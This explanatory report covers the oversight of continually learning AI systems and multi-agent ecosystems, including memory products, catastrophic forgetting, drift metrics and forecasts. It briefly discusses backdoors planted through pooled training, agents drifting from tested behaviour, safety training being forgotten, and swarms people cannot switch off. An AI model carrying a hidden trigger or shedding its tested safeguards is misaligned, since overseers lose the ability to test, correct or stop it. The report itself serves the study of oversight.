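# Overseeing and coordinating many AI systems that keep learning

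## What it means for AI systems to keep learning after release

Overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) means testing systems before release, watching them in use, investigating incidents and being able to intervene. Developers and governments worked out most of the methods for this on a small number of AI models that stay the same from release until a new version replaces them. By late 2026, two changes were straining those methods. Some systems now change with experience while people use them. Organisations also run many systems side by side, with different owners and jobs, so one system's output can become another's input. Either change can happen without the other, so anyone making an argument about "many learning systems" needs to make clear which change it depends on.

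### Models, agents and the release cycle

An AI model is a program that turns inputs into outputs using a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights by comparing the model's output on example data with the desired output, adjusting each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this an enormous number of times. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on text and typically have billions of weights or more.

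On its own, such a model only answers prompts. An agent is a model running in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, describes the loop as planning a step, acting with the available tools, observing the result, and starting again. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the outcomes back as new text. Many copies of one design can run at once. Each copy, called an instance, has its own context, which is the text the model has in front of it at that moment, including instructions, conversation, documents, and results of earlier steps. Because their contexts differ, ten thousand instances with the same weights can all be doing different things.

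A developer usually trains a model and then freezes it, meaning that its weights no longer change. Testers run the frozen model through benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and red-teamers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The developer then releases that same model and begins work on its successor. The tests are informative about later use because a given query draws on the same spread of possible answers no matter when it is asked or who asks it. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a 2026 position paper by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, calls these two properties temporal and user invariance.

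### Three levels of learning

Continual learning is a lasting change in a system's behaviour caused by its experience in use. Pacchiardi and colleagues write the probability that a system gives output y to input x as p(y | z, x), where z is the system's internal state, including anything changed by past use. If the system does not learn, z keeps its initial value and the probability of each answer depends only on x, but if it does learn, that probability can change over time for the same question. The paper distinguishes three levels, according to which part of z changes.

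Learning in context changes only the text the model reads. For example, if a user tells an assistant that the company writes dates with the day first, the assistant does so for the rest of the conversation. The effect ends when the session ends and the system drops the context. A person can read everything that changed because it is all in the transcript, though a transcript can be as long as a book.

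A system that learns in memory saves lessons in a store outside the model, such as a folder of notes, a database or a set of written procedures (which developers call "skills"). It writes to the store in one session and consults it in later ones, so a lesson lasts until a person or the system deletes or rewrites the entry. Most entries are in ordinary language, so a supervisor can read them and correct them by hand, but can't be certain from reading an entry how the model will act on it.

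Learning in weights changes the model itself, and the change lasts across sessions until further training overwrites it or someone restores an older copy. An overseer cannot read the weights to find out what the system learned, because one new fact may correspond to tiny shifts in millions of numbers, none of which means anything alone. The overseer has to infer what the system learned from how it now behaves. Pacchiardi and colleagues also put changes to an agent's architecture at this level.

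A system can therefore learn even when its underlying model is frozen. Pacchiardi and colleagues call a system "frozen" only if it has none of the three mechanisms. More often, the word means only that the weights are fixed. This meaning is more useful because the typical learning product of 2026 combines fixed weights with a growing memory.

The paper excludes a customer's one-off fine-tuning (a round of extra training on a small set of examples, to fit a model to a job) and a developer's release of a new version, since neither is continuous and automatic. Regular retraining blurs this distinction. Shopping and video sites have for years retrained their recommendation models on recent clicks, often on a fixed schedule. Nobody deliberates over each update, the new weights reflect what users did last week, and last month's test results come from a different model. For oversight purposes, this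 is learning in weights. It happens centrally, in one model that all users share, and the paper's scheme covers this case because it allows learning in memory or in weights to run separately for each user or feed a shared model.

### Memory in products

By late 2026, learning in context was universal and learning in memory was an ordinary product feature, but agents still forgot by default. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced *Agents that remember* (2026), a workshop that taught developers to add persistent memory, with the line, "Every time you close a session, your agent loses everything it learned."

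In May 2026 Anthropic added a feature called "dreaming" to Managed Agents, its hosted service for running agents, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). Between sessions, a background process rereads the records of past work and reorganises the agent's notes. According to the newsletter kenhuangus, one run takes an existing memory store and up to 100 past sessions, merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and writes the result to a new store, leaving the old one unchanged. An overseer can therefore compare the two versions and go back to the old one. Anthropic advertises memory and dreaming together as making its agents "self-learning systems", although the model's weights do not change.

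The hard part is choosing what to write down, because the model has to decide what is worth keeping before it knows what comes next, as Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) points out. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, a Chinese summary of that article, gives figures from a test in which models played the video game Pokémon Red with a memory folder. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, noted nearly everything, filled 413 files in 10,000 steps, and won one of the game's eight badges. Claude Fable 5 kept nine files of strategies, plans and checked rules and won four badges. Claude Opus 5.5 finished the game. These models differ in much besides their note-taking, so the badges do not measure memory alone. But the file counts matter for anyone who hopes to supervise a model by reading its notes, because a person could read nine files in an afternoon but not 413. The same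 experiments include an example of learning going wrong, in which Claude recorded the wrong location for a building, followed its own note and went in circles until a round of dreaming checked the note against the raw log and corrected it.

The session is also becoming a weaker boundary. Anthropic's guide *Building always-on agents* (November 2026) covers agents that run indefinitely and decide how and when to act across many sessions.

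Tests of whether all this makes agents better at a job over time have so far shown modest results. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark from more than 50 professionals in various fields, sets 120 tasks across 89 occupational roles. Each task is a sequence of five assignments within one role, and an agent must pass each assignment to unlock the next. Later assignments reward agents for using what they learned in earlier ones, such as a client's preferences or the quirks of a tool. In the paper's notation, a round of learning is (θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e), where U updates the weights θ and stored state s using experience e. The benchmark keeps θ frozen, so an agent can improve only through s, which holds its notes and skills.

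Even with feedback and a second try after a failure, the best of 17 combinations of model and harness, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the 600 levels and completed the whole ladder in 23.3% of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex passed 33.2% of the levels. Feedback and the second try together added a median of 5.3 percentage points. The scores are a fair measure of how far an agent gets in a connected job but a poor measure of learning, because they also depend on skill at the work. An agent that fails the second assignment because it handles spreadsheets badly never reaches the three where memory would matter most. The paper places products such as Codex and Claude Cowork on the lowest of five tiers of learning ability, where fixed rules determine what an agent learns from and when. It also reports early signs of the next tier, where the agent makes those choices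 during the work.

### Learning in weights and catastrophic forgetting

Learning in weights has an older and harder problem called catastrophic forgetting, in which later learning causes a substantial loss of earlier abilities. A neural network keeps its skills in the same weights. Training on a new task changes those weights to reduce errors on that task, and nothing in the basic procedure protects what the old tasks needed. A model that trains on legal documents and then only on medical ones can get worse at law. *Continual Learning Exam* recounts research from 1989 that showed new training overwriting old knowledge in this way. Refusing to help with a dangerous request is also a learned behaviour, so forgetting can affect safety as well as usefulness.

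Work from 2016 and 2017 explored several remedies. Replay mixes old examples in with the new. Distillation trains the updated model to reproduce the old model's outputs. Expansion gives the new task fresh weights of its own. Regularisation penalises movement in the weights that mattered before, and its best-known form, elastic weight consolidation, minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

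Here L_new is the error on the new task, θᵢ* is the value of weight i after training on the old task, Fᵢ estimates how strongly the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets how heavily forgetting is penalized. The formula reduces to ordinary training when λ is zero, while a very large λ means that the weights the old task relies on hardly change and the model learns little through them. More recent methods often keep the main weights fixed and train a small set of added weights for each new task.

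*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper and the most discussed recent attempt at the problem, starts from the observation that a standard language model has two kinds of memory with nothing between them. Its attention mechanism uses whatever is in the context but keeps none of it afterwards, while its other main layers hold what they learned in training and never change. The proposed design fills this gap with a chain of blocks that update at different rates. In the "wake" phase, the model takes in new material and the fast blocks change. In the "sleep" phase, it receives little or no input. It first unlocks fresh weights in a slower block and trains the enlarged network to reproduce what the smaller one could do with its recent memories, so that new knowledge is stored in the added weights and the old weights don't change. Then it "dreams" by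 generating practice texts, training isolated copies of itself on them, and learning to generate more of the kind that improved a copy's performance.

One experiment gave models two languages absent from their training, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. Scores for ordinary in-context learning dropped sharply once the models had to handle both, while the version with three stages of consolidation came close to its scores on each language alone. Another experiment tested models on facts from passages no longer in their context. The unmodified model answered 31.9% of questions correctly, compared with 33.4% after plain fine-tuning on a single passage and 48.9% after the full sleep procedure. When the model had to absorb 200 passages in one run, fine-tuning scored 32.0% and sleep 46.2%. SEAL, an earlier self-training method and the nearest rival, had reached 46.7% on the single-passage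 test and 43.2% on the 200-passage test, so sleep improved on it much less than on fine-tuning. The named models in these tests had between one and eight billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial ones.

None of this had visibly reached a product by the end of 2026. Google Research's October announcement of the method, *The sleep framework*, still describes language models after deployment as "largely static". A November commentary, *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch the Index, and Nobody Will Announce It* (Forrester, 2026), discusses the consequences under the heading of "if it ships". Products that learn in a form a supervisor can read are already sold, but general-purpose language models that learn in a form nobody can read are mostly still at the research stage.

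### What counts as an AI ecosystem

An AI ecosystem is a population of AI systems, usually with several owners, that affect one another through messages, markets, shared files or shared training data. The idea extends what Reid and colleagues call a multi-agent system, in which two or more agents can affect what each other does or knows. Markets and training data matter because they can carry influence between systems that nobody connected on purpose. A workable test is whether removing one system would lead the others to behave differently. The definition doesn't include learning, because interaction and learning can each occur without the other.

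| Case | Many? | Learning? | An ecosystem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 agents of one developer on a mathematical problem | Many instances, one model | Within the run | Only in a loose sense |
| One model, retrained daily | No | Yes, in weights | No |
| A thousand company forks of one model | Yes | Yes, separately | Only once links form |
| Rival pricing programs in one market | Yes | If they adjust to results | Yes |

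The number of agents is a poor measure of how hard a population is to oversee, as the real case in the top row shows. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an internal system's proof that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time, a question open for about 90 years. OpenAI used 10,000 agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). Willison's note, also titled *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), quotes the company's timetable. The effort began after rumours on 1 September, and the agents had their answer about 88 hours after the first of them started. A version for the proof-checking language Lean took another 17 hours. Despite their number, the agents varied little. They had one owner and a common purpose, and OpenAI could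 stop or inspect every one of them. They presumably learned in context, and perhaps from shared results, but over less than four days.

When a developer retrains a model every day, everyone who uses it on a given day gets the same weights, even if that is millions of people. One round of tests therefore covers all of them until the next retraining, unless each user's copy also keeps its own memory.

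Suppose a thousand companies each take a copy of that model, called a fork, and keep training it on their own business. After a year there are a thousand different models, and testing one reveals less and less about the rest. As long as each fork works only within its own company, removing one doesn't affect the others, so they don't form an ecosystem. Two forks become linked when they start negotiating a supply contract with each other. Even forks with no link can fail in the same way, because they inherit the original model's flaws.

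Pricing programs show that AI systems can form an ecosystem with very little contact. Each shop's program tracks its rivals' prices and sets its own. The programs exchange no messages and their owners are competitors, but each program's price is an input to the others' decisions. Programs that follow fixed rules don't learn, but those that revise their rules based on past profits do, and economists have run experiments to test whether these learning programs end up keeping prices high.

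### How organisations used agents in mid-2026

Most organisations were some way from doing any of this. Reid and colleagues consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent startups about practice in mid-2026, and found two dominant patterns. Inside the organisation, agents help employees write code, do research or arrange meetings, where a person can review the output or a program can check it. With customers, firms use agents that have a narrow job and strict limits, for instance to extract information from submitted documents, or to answer queries from a handbook and refuse when they find no relevant source.

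The researchers found that "multi-agent coordination by design is rare." Organisations have several agents but don't connect them into systems, and the researchers had not yet seen a firm deliberately link agents across business functions through explicit protocols. When a customer-service system contains several agents, one typically routes the query to a specialist, hands over the entire context and drops out, so often only one is active at a time. Coding tools are the main exception, since they start worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel.

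The evidence comes from conversations with selected firms, and the researchers describe it as a snapshot of a fast-moving market. It may well miss what the most advanced users do; OpenAI's mathematical run, for example, came only weeks after publication. But as a description of ordinary business, it helps counter the idea that dense societies of agents already exist.

It also shows where agents become linked without anyone planning it. Agents that serve different employees work in the same documents, calendars and codebases, and build on each other's edits. Many firms buy their agents from specialist suppliers or get them inside the office software they already use, so many organisations end up with systems from the same source. Consumers run general-purpose agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes with no risk department to approve them. Reid and colleagues, who classify deployments by how much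 governance the agents share, report that these consumer agents have begun to turn up as "users" of companies' customer services. The company's agent, which was tested on human customers, then has to deal with another agent.

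## Why many learning systems may be harder to oversee, and whether there will be many

In mid-2026 dense populations of learning agents were still a forecast. The case for worrying about them depends on several claims that different writers make separately. Put together, they are six premises for the conclusion that many learning systems are harder to oversee than a few frozen models:

1. AI systems will be many, and they will learn separately.
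2. A learning system can leave the state in which its developer tested it.
3. Systems that adapt to one another need not settle, and together they can produce outcomes that none of them shows alone.
4. Many systems can share a fault, or pass one on.
5. The work of monitoring grows faster than the capacity to do it.
6. No overseer can see or act across the whole.

This conclusion is only about how hard the systems are to oversee, not how much harm they do. A thousand weak systems could be harder to keep track of than one strong system and still do less damage. A good deal depends on the premise that there will be many learners, which writers on the subject tend to cover in a few sentences. If there are only a few, developers can retest each of them, and the worries about monitoring and about seeing the whole become much smaller.

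### Where the premises come from

The argument combines two lines of research. Work on continual learning supplies the premises about testing and monitoring. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that a model can forget its safety training like any other skill. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, the researcher Stephanie Chan (2026) adds that developers evaluate a static model, so the results may not hold once the model changes, and that current evaluation methods cost too much to repeat continually.

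According to Chan, how serious this is depends on how many models there are, how often they update and how large the updates are. One of her scenarios is a hypothetical in which every company in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American firms, has its own model that updates every minute. She asks her audience whether this is realistic. It would produce 500 × 60 × 24 = 720,000 new versions a day. An overseer who also wanted to know how the models interact would have 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 possible pairs to check. Nobody would test every version, since most updates would change very little, but at this scale a method designed for a few releases a year can't simply be run more often.

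The management writer Tom Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, puts the limit of human attention far lower. He guesses that people can follow fewer than ten agents, and he thinks governments should outlaw large swarms. Nobody had to follow each of OpenAI's 10,000 mathematical agents, because a proof checker could test what they produced together, but most work has no such checker.

The other line of research concerns agents that interact. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a Cooperative AI Foundation report with more than 40 contributors, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) object that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact with one another. They expect these interactions because agents that act on their own and adapt in use will have a competitive advantage, and because agents will meet more often as their use spreads.

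They also argue that making each agent safe will not be enough. Agents that faithfully serve different people can still come into conflict if those people's interests diverge. Error rates that are acceptable in one system can compound across a network. And a group can have capabilities or goals that nobody can ascribe to any member. They sort the resulting failures into types and call for research on all of them. But they acknowledge that such systems were rare when the report appeared, and that most of those in existence, such as the robots in automated warehouses, were tightly controlled.

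*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) brought the same idea to general readers in November 2026. It defines an unruly swarm as a population of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that nobody can predict by aligning the agents one at a time. To align an agent is to make it act on the values its developers intend. Bariach and Law give two reasons to expect such swarms. Agents that are each aligned may not be aligned as a group, and no shared environment will contain only aligned agents. They accept that safer agents probably make for a safer population, but they ask developers and governments to invest as seriously in the rules and incentives among agents as in the agents themselves.

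The last premise concerns who would enforce such rules. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, thinks the most likely outcome is that a few platforms each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. This is a narrower claim than "no overseer can see anything", because each platform would see its own part very well.

Neither Hammond and colleagues nor Bariach and Law defend all six premises. Their arguments would apply even to agents with frozen weights, as long as the agents respond to one another, while the research on continual learning would apply even to a single system learning alone. The claim that the problems of interaction and continual learning will arrive together and make each other worse therefore needs separate support.

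### How 272 experts rated the risk

The largest survey to cover the question is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's answers and reasons from each round. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. One of the 24 was "multi-agent risks", which covers conflict and collusion among agents, cascading failures, selection pressures and new security weaknesses. Experts rated severity only in fields they said they knew, and 109 said they knew this one.

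For each risk, an expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

Multi-agent risk was not among the five most severe risks under business as usual. Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks shared the highest average severity, 3.49 on the five-point scale, and false information came fifth with 3.44. Even with precautions, the panel gave multi-agent risk at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but it did so for all 24 risks, so the figure is weak evidence about this one in particular. The panel's estimates may also be too high for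 all the risks, because some participants nominated themselves and, as Saeri and colleagues note, specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do.

The ranking is more informative than the percentages, and the experts' written comments help explain it. One participant called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own". If so, the ranking understates their importance, because the damage from a swarm of hacking agents would count under cyberattacks. Another expected a growing number of narrow systems, each pursuing a limited goal such as profit or user engagement, and so predicted many smaller failures rather than one all-or-nothing outcome. A third feared that people would depend so completely on millions of interacting agents that they could no longer switch them off to find out what was wrong. These experts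 disagree less about whether there will be many systems than about whether having many makes a catastrophe more likely or leads to smaller accidents instead.

### Bounded services and a handful of powerful systems

Eric Drexler gave the best-known reason to welcome a world of many systems in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He objected to picturing advanced AI as one agent with its own goals. He observed that engineers build systems for tasks, such as translation, chip layout or diagnosis, and give each system the data, time and computing power for its task. He argued that a large enough collection of such services, including services that develop new services, could do everything people expect of a superintelligence without any of them needing open-ended aims or a plan for the world. Drexler also separated learning from use. Developers would gather experience from many places,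 train on it centrally, and then release a product with a known job.

If that happens, specialisation makes oversight easier. A narrow job gives testers a clear standard, an overseer can compare the answers of independently built services, and a service that misbehaves can be replaced without disturbing the rest. Drexler accepts that there will be many systems but denies that each will keep learning without limit.

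The customer-service agents of mid-2026, with their narrow tasks and refusals, look much like this. But most of them run on general-purpose models and stay narrow mainly because of their instructions and permissions, both of which a later update can loosen. Customers also want a system that remembers them, which creates commercial pressure against separating learning from use. And limiting each service doesn't guarantee that a combination of them is limited. Hammond and colleagues, who list Drexler's report among safety proposals that rely on several AI systems, warn that new goals or capabilities can emerge when people combine components that are harmless separately.

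Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now leads Safe Superintelligence, focuses on a smaller number of systems. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said the most likely outcome is that several very powerful AIs will be created at roughly the same time. "The whole problem is the power," he said. He can see things going well "at least for quite some time" if the first several such systems care about sentient life. He also expects rival companies to converge on similar safety strategies as the power of their systems becomes obvious, and thinks it would help if someone found a way to cap that power.

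As an objection to the six-premise argument, this means that the systems that matter most will be few enough for their makers to negotiate over, and that the many weaker ones are a secondary problem. But Sutskever does not expect those few to be alike. Later in the conversation he describes "lots of narrow superintelligent AIs", with companies occupying different niches. One might be much better at some complicated area of business, and another at litigation. "Competition loves specialization," he says, in markets as in evolution. The niches last because a company that has spent heavily on computing and experience to master one field has a lead that others would rather not pay to reproduce. So Sutskever's remarks, which seem to support a world of few systems, also include an argument for separate learning.

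### Why learners might multiply

The first argument for the first premise is that learning on the job is useful. Patel's 2026 essay *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* compares agents that leave notes for their successors to a line of saxophone students. Each has never touched the instrument, plays once, and writes down advice for the next. No student will play well on the first attempt, however long the line and however good the notes, because some skills have to build up in the learner. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, the introduction to a series of posts on AI safety, makes a similar point about research. AI agents collectively gain experience far faster than any scientist, but nothing has yet turned that experience into the ability that people acquire over years of practice.

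If systems do start to learn this way, they should become less alike, because their experiences will differ. Patel counts fewer than five prominent "AI minds" today, all much alike because they learned from roughly the same data. Sutskever gives Patel the same explanation, adding that differences begin to appear in the later stages of training, where companies make different choices. A model that learned in a hospital for a year and one that learned in a shipyard would have much less in common than today's models do.

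Specialised forks of general models already exist. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey led by the Chinese technology company Huawei, examines more than 20 industrial models in coding, cybersecurity, healthcare, finance and law. It describes a family tree in which a general model gives rise to industry models, which companies train further for particular applications and then connect to tools and workflows. The industrial models often beat the general models they came from on tests in their own field, which gives companies a reason to make them. But their owners update them through separate releases, so the survey is weak evidence for many systems that learn continuously, though it is good evidence for many specialised ones.

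It also points out that when a better general model comes out, a fork's owner can either stay with the old model, whose ability limits everything built on it, or pay to rebuild the specialised skills on the new one. General models have improved so quickly that a fork can lose its advantage before it has recovered the cost of its training. Jiang and colleagues want ways to transfer what a fork has learned to a new base model. If those work, owners will keep forks longer, and the forks will have more time to diverge.

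Patel expects customers to keep these systems in any case. A programmer can now start a project with one company's agent and finish it with a rival's, because neither has learned much about the project that the other could not read in the files. Once a model has improved through months of work in an organisation, changing supplier would be like dismissing an experienced employee and training a new one. Many separate learners would remain, but they would depend on a few suppliers, each with access to thousands of them, so the population would be less fragmented than one would expect from the number of learners.

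Open-weight models, which anyone can download, would be much harder to monitor. Anyone with a copy can let it keep learning, and the original developer can't inspect the copy, merge it back or recall it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a later post in the same series on continual learning, predicts that once continual learning is widespread, people will release open models that learn without any limit. This is about as strong an argument as there is that some separate learners will exist, but it leaves open how many people would use them.

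### Pooling what the copies learn

A developer with a million copies of a model at work in the economy could combine what they learn into one model, rather than end up with a million different ones. In conversation with Sutskever, Patel describes copies of a single model that learn different jobs at the same time and then combine what they have learned. Human workers cannot merge their minds this way. The resulting model would be able to do every job, and Patel thinks it would amount to superintelligence even if it never improved its own design.

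Developers would have strong reasons to do this, because the model with the most users would get the most experience, improve fastest and attract more users. In the later essay, Patel predicts that developers will subsidise customers who let the model train on their work, much as Google gives away search, and may withhold their best models from customers who refuse. He concedes that merging many sets of altered weights may be harder than updating one set, and he gives no method for doing it, but he expects researchers to solve the problem in time.

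This prediction is hard to reconcile with his other one, that AI minds will become more diverse, because pooling removes the differences that separate experience creates. Both could come true if each developer pools within its own customer base, which would leave only perhaps five or ten minds, though they would be less alike than today's.

Pooling faces obstacles besides the technical one. A bank will hesitate to let what a model has learned about its lending strategy go into a model that its competitors use. Pooling also lets every user influence the shared weights, and Patel himself asks how a developer would stop someone from planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, that then reaches everybody. An overseer would have only one learner to retest, but any fault the test missed would be in the model everyone uses.

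Patel challenged Sutskever's picture of niches by raising the possibility of pooling. He argued that the first company with a human-like learner could assign a copy to every job. Sutskever called the argument valid but said he had a "strong intuition" that events will not go that way in practice. The two best-known forecasts on this point therefore differ because of a judgement about markets, for which neither man offers data.

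### The cost of serving separate weights

A more exact objection to a world of private models is the cost of running them. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chips must read weights from memory and do arithmetic with them. Reading is the slower step, but once the chips have read a weight they can use it for many customers' texts, so providers process requests together in batches. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese open-weight model, uses its chips fully only if it is writing more than 2,400 texts at once. A private copy with a single user might be a hundred or more times less efficient.

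The essay states these figures without a derivation, but a simple one reproduces them. Let W be the number of weights in the model and A the number it uses for any one token. DeepSeek V3 is a sparse model, which sends each token through only a part of its weights, so A is much smaller than W. Let r be the number of weights the chips can read per second, and c the number of multiply-and-add steps they can do per second. A large batch of B texts needs nearly all the weights between them, so each round of tokens takes W/r seconds of reading and B × A/c seconds of arithmetic. The chips stop waiting for memory when the two times are equal:

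B = (c/r) × (W/A)

For a chip such as Nvidia's H100, c/r is about 300. If a model uses an eighth of its weights per token, the break-even batch is 300 × 8 = 2,400, which matches Patel's figure. "More than 2,400" is a cautious estimate because DeepSeek V3 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights per token, or about one in 18, which raises the break-even batch to roughly 5,400.

The same quantities show how much more machine time each token uses when the model serves a lone user. When the model writes a single text, each token uses A/r seconds, nearly all of it spent reading. In a full batch, each token uses A/c seconds. The first figure is c/r times the second, or about 300 times as large. Real systems fall short of full efficiency even with large batches, so "a hundredfold or more" is a reasonable summary.

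A firm of 800 people who each keep three agents busy would generate 2,400 texts at once, so a large company could run a private model at little extra cost per token, but a household could not. Patel concludes that the economics of personalised weights strongly favour big organisations. On these figures, the world might support thousands of separately trained copies of the largest models, but not the billions needed to give everyone a private copy.

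The calculation limits how many systems can have their own full set of weights, but systems can also learn separately without one. Patel says the limit applies only if what a company teaches its model requires changing all the weights. If it fits into a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights beside the frozen ones, thousands of customers can share the main model in a single batch while each keeps its own adapter. Chan considers adapters an incomplete solution because they mostly absorb one round of training and don't build on it over time. Storing memory as text avoids the need for separate weights altogether, since the notes are only more context for a shared model. Smaller models also make separate weights more practical. If a model uses all its weights for every token, W/A is 1 and the break-even batch falls to about 300, which a firm of 100 people could reach on the same assumption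 of three agents each. Several of the specialist models that Jiang and colleagues describe, including one for law and one for cybersecurity, have only eight billion weights.

### Tested snapshots outside, unbounded learners inside

Developers may also decide that the most capable learners are too risky to release. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* distinguishes bounded updates from unbounded ones, which can move an agent arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested. The post predicts that companies probably won't offer the public agents whose updates are both unbounded and unreadable. They would keep such agents mostly in-house, give a few trusted partners access for hard research problems, and release frequent snapshots. Each snapshot would be a copy of the agent at one moment, which the company would test and then use to replace the previous one. Customers'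 systems could still learn on the job, but only in bounded and preferably readable ways.

The reason to build unbounded learners is that the hardest work may need them. The post quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that a system cannot invent whole new fields of knowledge, and then further fields on top of those, from notes and context alone. Byrnes doubts that language models can do this by any means, but holds that if they can, they will need continual changes to their weights. Ordinary office work may not require such changes, and if agents with readable memory can do most white-collar jobs, a developer gives up little by offering the public only those agents.

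The forecast is tentative. It assumes that open-weight developers will not force a change by releasing unbounded learners that work much better, and that regulators will not press companies to narrow the gap between the models they use and the ones they sell. Patel points to another pressure to narrow that gap. He notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but did not release it to the public until June. A company that delays releasing a frozen model loses sales, but if the model learns mainly from use, the company also loses four months of experience, during which a rival with a weaker model could catch up.

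At the end of 2026, practice is closer to the snapshot forecast than to a world of private weights. Learning products still keep their weights fixed, and owners of industrial forks release them in versions. The first premise is therefore true of memory, since each customer's agent builds up its own store, but unproven for weights. If the forecast holds, there will be a few unbounded learners inside the companies that built them and a very large number of bounded ones outside. Outside overseers would then have the least access to the systems that can change the most. The safety of the bounded systems would depend on how far an update can take a model from the version that passed its tests.

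## How a system drifts away from the behaviour that was tested

Suppose a developer tests a customer-service assistant in January, and by July the assistant is approving more refunds. Customers may be sending different requests, in which case the assistant has not changed. The developer may have chosen to replace the model, on a known date. Or the assistant may have learned from its work to approve more refunds. Only the last of these is behavioural drift, which is the difference that learning causes between how a system behaves now and how it behaved when its developer tested it.

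### A measure of drift

An evaluator can rule out the effect of changing requests by giving both versions the same ones. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for running language models safely at work, define the drift between consecutive versions as

D(t, t+1) = P[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here x is a request drawn from those the system has to handle, and gₜ(x) is what version t decides to do with it, such as answer, decline, pass it to a person or authorise an action. D is the probability that the two versions decide the same request differently. The evaluator estimates D by running both versions on a fixed set of requests and counting the disagreements. The formula works for any two versions, but an overseer most needs D(0, t), the distance between the version that passed its tests and the current one.

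This distance can become large even if every update is small. Suppose a system makes yes-or-no decisions, and each daily update flips a random 0.2% of them, so p = 0.002. The chance that a given decision never flips in n days is (1 − p)ⁿ. Over 180 days this comes to about 0.70, so about 30% of decisions have flipped at least once. Some of them will have flipped back. If qₙ is the share that differs from the tested version after n updates, then

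qₙ₊₁ = qₙ(1 − p) + (1 − qₙ)p

because a decision differs tomorrow if it differs today and doesn't flip, or if it matches today and does. Starting from q₀ = 0, the solution is qₙ = ½[1 − (1 − 2p)ⁿ], which gives about 26% after 180 days. An evaluator who compared each day's version with the previous day's on 500 requests would have seen, on average, one changed decision a day.

The total depends on the pattern of updates, which in practice is not random. If learning only turns refusals into approvals, nothing flips back. If the same few borderline requests keep flipping back and forth, the total stays tiny. The total is highest when no decision flips twice, at 180 × 0.2% = 36%. A daily change of 0.2% could therefore mean almost no drift or a different answer to about a third of all requests, and only a comparison with the tested version can show which.

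Abbas and colleagues point out that D doesn't show whether a changed decision is an improvement, and that it misses changes in what an answer contains. If an assistant answers a medical question correctly in January and wrongly in July, both responses count as "answered". Because language models choose their words partly at random, even a frozen model sometimes makes different decisions on the same input, so the evaluator has to measure that variation first.

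### How much scores change between releases

New releases give some idea of how much retraining can change a model's behaviour. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) audited three successive generations of four open model lines: Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. They gave each model 200 questions from each of five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety, worded in three ways. From one generation to the next, scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points. In their simulation of unchanged models, chance alone produced a change of 2.2 points. Of the changes between generations, 47.5% were for the worse. Qwen's truthfulness score rose from 42.5% to 51.3% and then fell to 24.7%.

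Fan and colleagues call this "score drift", but it comes from developers' releases rather than from learning in use. It probably understates how many answers changed, because a model that starts getting ten questions right and ten others wrong keeps the same score. The average change in score is therefore roughly a minimum for D on these questions. The models were small, with at most 12 billion weights, some generations were larger than their predecessors, and four of the five tests were modified versions. Fan and colleagues therefore limit their advice to measuring again after each release.

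Commercial models change too. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models gave substantially fewer default refusals than the versions before them, while the rate for one pair of Qwen models rose slightly. An overseer knows when a new version is released and can schedule tests for it, but a system that learns in use changes without a release date to plan around.

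### Forgetting safety training

Developers usually teach a model its safe behaviour near the end of training, so that later training can't undo it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the last-mover advantage and argues that continual learning removes it, because the model keeps learning from use after its safety training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that nothing in the weights protects the habit of refusing harmful requests from catastrophic forgetting.

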